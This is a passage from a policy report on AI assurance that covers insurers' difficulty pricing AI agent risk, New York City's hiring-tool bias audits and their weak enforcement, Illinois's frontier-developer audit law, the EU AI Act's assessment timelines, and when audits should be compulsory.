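But the insurer doesn't know that certification halves the risk. To find out, it needs records of losses from both certified and uncertified agents. Forty hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim a year, would produce one claim every two and a half years on average, so the insurer would wait a very long time for enough claims to compare. By then, the agents would have changed so much that the early claims might be irrelevant.

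Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent. If 1,000 hospitals use unrelated systems and each has a 1% chance each year of a £1 million claim, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 600. If all 1,000 hospitals use AI agents that run on the same model, one bad update could affect every hospital. With a 1% chance of such an update each year, the average loss is still £10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay £1 billion at once. Certifying each agent separately would do little to reduce this risk.

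Insurers also have to make clear which losses their policies cover. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in January 2024. If the hospital agent misses a heart attack, the insurers covering medical negligence, faulty products and cyber incidents could each argue that another should pay. Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI losses. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI.

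AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, could build useful records because it also works in insurance for AI agents. But it launched the certificate only in 2025, so any discount it offers now must be based mainly on judgement.

### The size of the British market

One official count found 161 British firms that sell AI assurance, and another found 524. The difference probably has more to do with definitions than with growth. Any count should include a start-up that only tests AI agents, but only a broad one would include an accountancy firm with a small AI team or a software company that sells a monitoring tool. Of the 524 firms in the government's 2024 market report, only 84 specialised in AI assurance.

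The same report estimated that the 524 firms contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy, and that this could grow to £6.5 billion by 2035. That would require growth of about 18% a year for eleven years. The forecast assumes that the market takes its opportunities to grow, so it isn't evidence that buyers will want assurance.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Governments can also make audits compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool.

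The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in late 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

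The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including people's. The employer decides whether its tool meets this test. Two companies could use identical software in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

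The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Employers with bad results had reason not to post them, because doing so could help a rejected applicant to sue. The fine for not posting was at most $1,500 a day per violation, and the city acted only on complaints.

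Even a posted audit may be unreliable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many of the audits lacked information on applicants' sex or race. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none got through. The true ratio for women would be 0.67, but the auditor would still report 0.8. Some employers and auditors also replaced the previous year's online audit with the new one, so readers couldn't compare them.

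In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 posted audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

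The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement should produce better audits, but it won't reveal which employers have wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The city could find out by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims.

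### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois has avoided much of this uncertainty by setting numerical thresholds in its law. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company should know whether it meets both conditions, though the second could miss a capable model trained more efficiently.

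The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties start on 1 January 2028. From then, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying with the law, and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

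The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before the governor signed it contains more detail on the audit:

| Subject | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Competence | the auditor can call on people with technical expertise in frontier model safety |
| Access | everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
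| Security | the developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking |
| Report | any material departures from the law, an assessment of internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest |
| Penalty | up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The right of access is an improvement on the voluntary arrangements, in which each developer decides what to show. The independence rules are weaker, because the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, and the bill doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer advice. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

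The penalties are small for such large companies. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least that much. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity and the state attorney general's attention.

Illinois also lets companies decide much of what they are audited against. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether developers comply with their own standards, which rewards vague promises. The same article reports that New York State passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry. If the federal government introduces equivalent audits, the Illinois bill would let developers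 meet the federal requirements instead.

The hospital can't use this law to get its agent checked, because the supplier is far too small to be covered. But from 2028 it should be able to read an audit report on the company that developed the underlying model, which it can't count on today.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk AI systems assess themselves instead of requiring an outside check. A provider follows a set procedure, prepares technical documents and signs a declaration, as makers of many ordinary CE-marked goods do.

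The dates changed in 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, partly to give companies time to understand standards that were still in development. As of December 2026, the position is:

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
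| Stand-alone high-risk biometric systems | the provider if it fully follows harmonised standards, and otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | a notified body, if the law on that product requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | the developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | since 2 August 2025 |

The rule on biometric systems gives companies a reason to follow the standards, because doing so spares them an outside assessment. However, nearly all the standards are unfinished. If that is still true in December 2027, many of these companies will need an assessment by a notified body. The amendments are meant to prevent a shortage of these certifiers by letting them apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the relevant product law. Some certifiers approved under product laws can also start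 assessing high-risk AI before their AI Act approval comes through.

If the supplier sells the hospital agent in the EU, its duties will depend on what it intends the agent to do. Software that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but software that decides which emergency patients need help first is high-risk and may also count as a medical device. The supplier therefore has a strong incentive to describe the agent as an administrative tool, even if patients write to it about chest pain. New York's employers have a similar incentive to understate how much weight they give a hiring tool.

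### When to make audits compulsory

A voluntary scheme attracts only firms that expect to gain from it. If most firms stay out, a buyer learns little from one firm's lack of a certificate. A compulsory audit also covers firms that would never volunteer, which often need checking most.

But a firm that buys an audit only because the law requires it will usually want the cheapest one that complies. Suppose a careful assessment of an AI agent costs £40,000 and a superficial one costs £4,000. If regulators accept both, such a firm saves £36,000 by choosing the superficial one, and careful assessors lose business. This happened in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory but often false until the experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

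Compulsory certification would also be expensive. Even at £300 each, certifying all 5.6 million British organisations under Cyber Essentials would cost them about £1.7 billion a year, and the government would have to pay for enforcement on top of that. Jarnecki thinks the government has offered too many incentives and no penalties, but still doubts that making the scheme compulsory for everyone would be worth the cost of enforcement.

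For ordinary AI products, purchasing rules seem the better place to start. A public health service could refuse to buy any patient-facing agent without an independent check of its identity controls and booking lock. It could approve the assessors, look up each certificate before paying and refuse to renew the contract if the certificate lapsed. Unlike New York's officials, it wouldn't have to work out who was using the technology, because suppliers would come to it. But the rule would need to stay narrow, because a long list of requirements would shut out small suppliers and tempt the rest to treat the checks as paperwork.

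Purchasing rules do less to control frontier developers. A government that needs the best model may have only a few suppliers to choose from, and will find it hard to reject one over a poor audit. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers, so they can't demand assurance through a contract. The developers' pledges under the White House accord are voluntary, so a company that finds its auditor inconvenient can abandon them. The case for a legal duty is therefore much stronger for frontier developers, and the duty is cheaper to enforce because there are only a handful of them.

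Illinois has until January 2028 to prepare for the first of these audits. From January 2027, it can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. It could use some of that money to hire people who can tell from an audit file whether the auditor did the work. New York City tried to manage without such staff.
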